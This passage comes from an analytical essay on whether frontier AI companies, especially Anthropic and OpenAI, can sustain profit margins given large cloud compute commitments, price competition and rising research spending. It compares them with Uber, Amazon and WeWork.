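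Anthropic must pay for most of the rest whether or not it uses the capacity. These commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total at least $276.2 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered, so construction delays would postpone the payments.

The other reply is that a company can resell computing it doesn't need. SpaceX has shown that this works by renting out much of Colossus, but it found a customer during a shortage. Resale is good protection for a company that loses customers to a competitor, but it works poorly when the whole market shrinks. If Anthropic had too many chips because demand for AI had slowed, OpenAI and the cloud companies would probably have too many as well, and they would all be trying to resell them at once.

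Zitron thinks the market may well shrink. He cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins have stayed flat at large US companies outside the biggest technology firms, and that many companies now see AI use as a cost to control. Anthropic's customers as a group aren't yet limiting their spending, and the number who spend at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Slok's findings make it harder to assume that spending will keep multiplying, but they don't show that customers will stop paying, because companies often adopt a technology well before it raises their profits.

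### What will determine long-run margins

Anthropic's margins are sensitive to prices. If it had charged 20 percent less in the third quarter for the same usage, it would have spent about 73 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing instead of 58. It spent roughly 73 cents in the first quarter, when it lost $1.67 billion.

Competition from downloadable models limits what the frontier companies can charge, especially for routine work that many models can do. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic makes a margin of 15 to 25 percent on high-volume API customers and more than 60 percent on light subscribers. If that estimate is right, cheap downloadable models threaten the part of Anthropic's business with the least room to cut prices.

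PitchBook, however, argues that a lead on benchmarks lasts six to twelve months, but that large customers can't easily remove Claude Code because they have built it into their software development. This argument has some merit. Although replacing a model takes one line of code, checking that hundreds of automated tasks still work can take months.

These ties may not be very strong. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers disliking several of its Opus models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, customers respond to model quality within months. Revenue still rose by 47 percent that quarter, which suggests that customers mostly kept their existing work with Claude and took some of their new projects elsewhere. Losing new projects is enough to hurt a company that has fallen behind in a market where most of next year's use is new.

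Amodei expects margins to hold because only a few companies can afford to compete. But a small number of sellers doesn't guarantee high prices when most of their costs are fixed. In the contract example above, a company with revenue of 150 has already paid for a third more computing than it uses. Serving another customer would add almost nothing to its costs, so it gains from cutting its price to almost any level that puts the idle chips to use. Airlines with empty seats have the same incentive, and few of them earn high margins. Chips were scarce in 2026, so the pressure to cut prices was weak. It will grow if the data centers now under contract open faster than demand rises.

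If one company halves its cost per token, it can keep the whole saving as extra margin until its rivals catch up. Competition is then likely to force it to pass most of the saving on to customers. Lower prices can still help the company break even if people use more than twice as many tokens when the price halves. They have done so far, but engineering improvements can't guarantee that demand will keep growing this way.

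Research spending may matter more than any of these, and the companies have given no sign of wanting to slow down. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Rijo reports that Anthropic also warned in its November 2 filing that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

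AI could make research cheaper by doing work that now requires expensive staff. But it could also make each dollar spent on research computing more productive, which would give every company a reason to buy more. As long as better models attract customers quickly, I expect the second effect to be larger, and research budgets to grow until investors refuse to fund them or better models stop bringing in more revenue.

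### The comparison with Uber and Amazon

Defenders of the AI companies often point out that Uber and Amazon also lost money for years. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a company that loses money while it grows can still become very profitable later.

Anthropic compares better with Uber than OpenAI does on the size of its losses. Uber had accumulated a deficit of about $33 billion before its first profitable year. OpenAI's operating losses from January 2025 to September 2026 came to about $49 billion, even without its stock pay for 2026. Anthropic has used only about $10 billion of the money it has raised since its founding.

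The three businesses also have different costs. Uber pays its drivers for each ride, so its largest cost falls when customers take fewer rides. Amazon could use its early warehouses for many years, even if a competitor built better ones. A frontier AI company has to keep paying for new models and for computing it ordered years earlier, so its losses could continue, or return, after its sales stop growing.

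Comparing the AI companies with Uber and Amazon also leaves out companies that failed. WeWork is a closer match in one respect, because it signed long leases on buildings and rented out desks on short contracts. It could not cut its rent when tenants left, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Anthropic also has long commitments and customers who can leave, on a much larger scale. But its revenue already exceeds its computing bill by a wide margin, and it has about $254 billion to draw on if growth slows. OpenAI has less money and is spending it much faster, so a slowdown would hurt it sooner.
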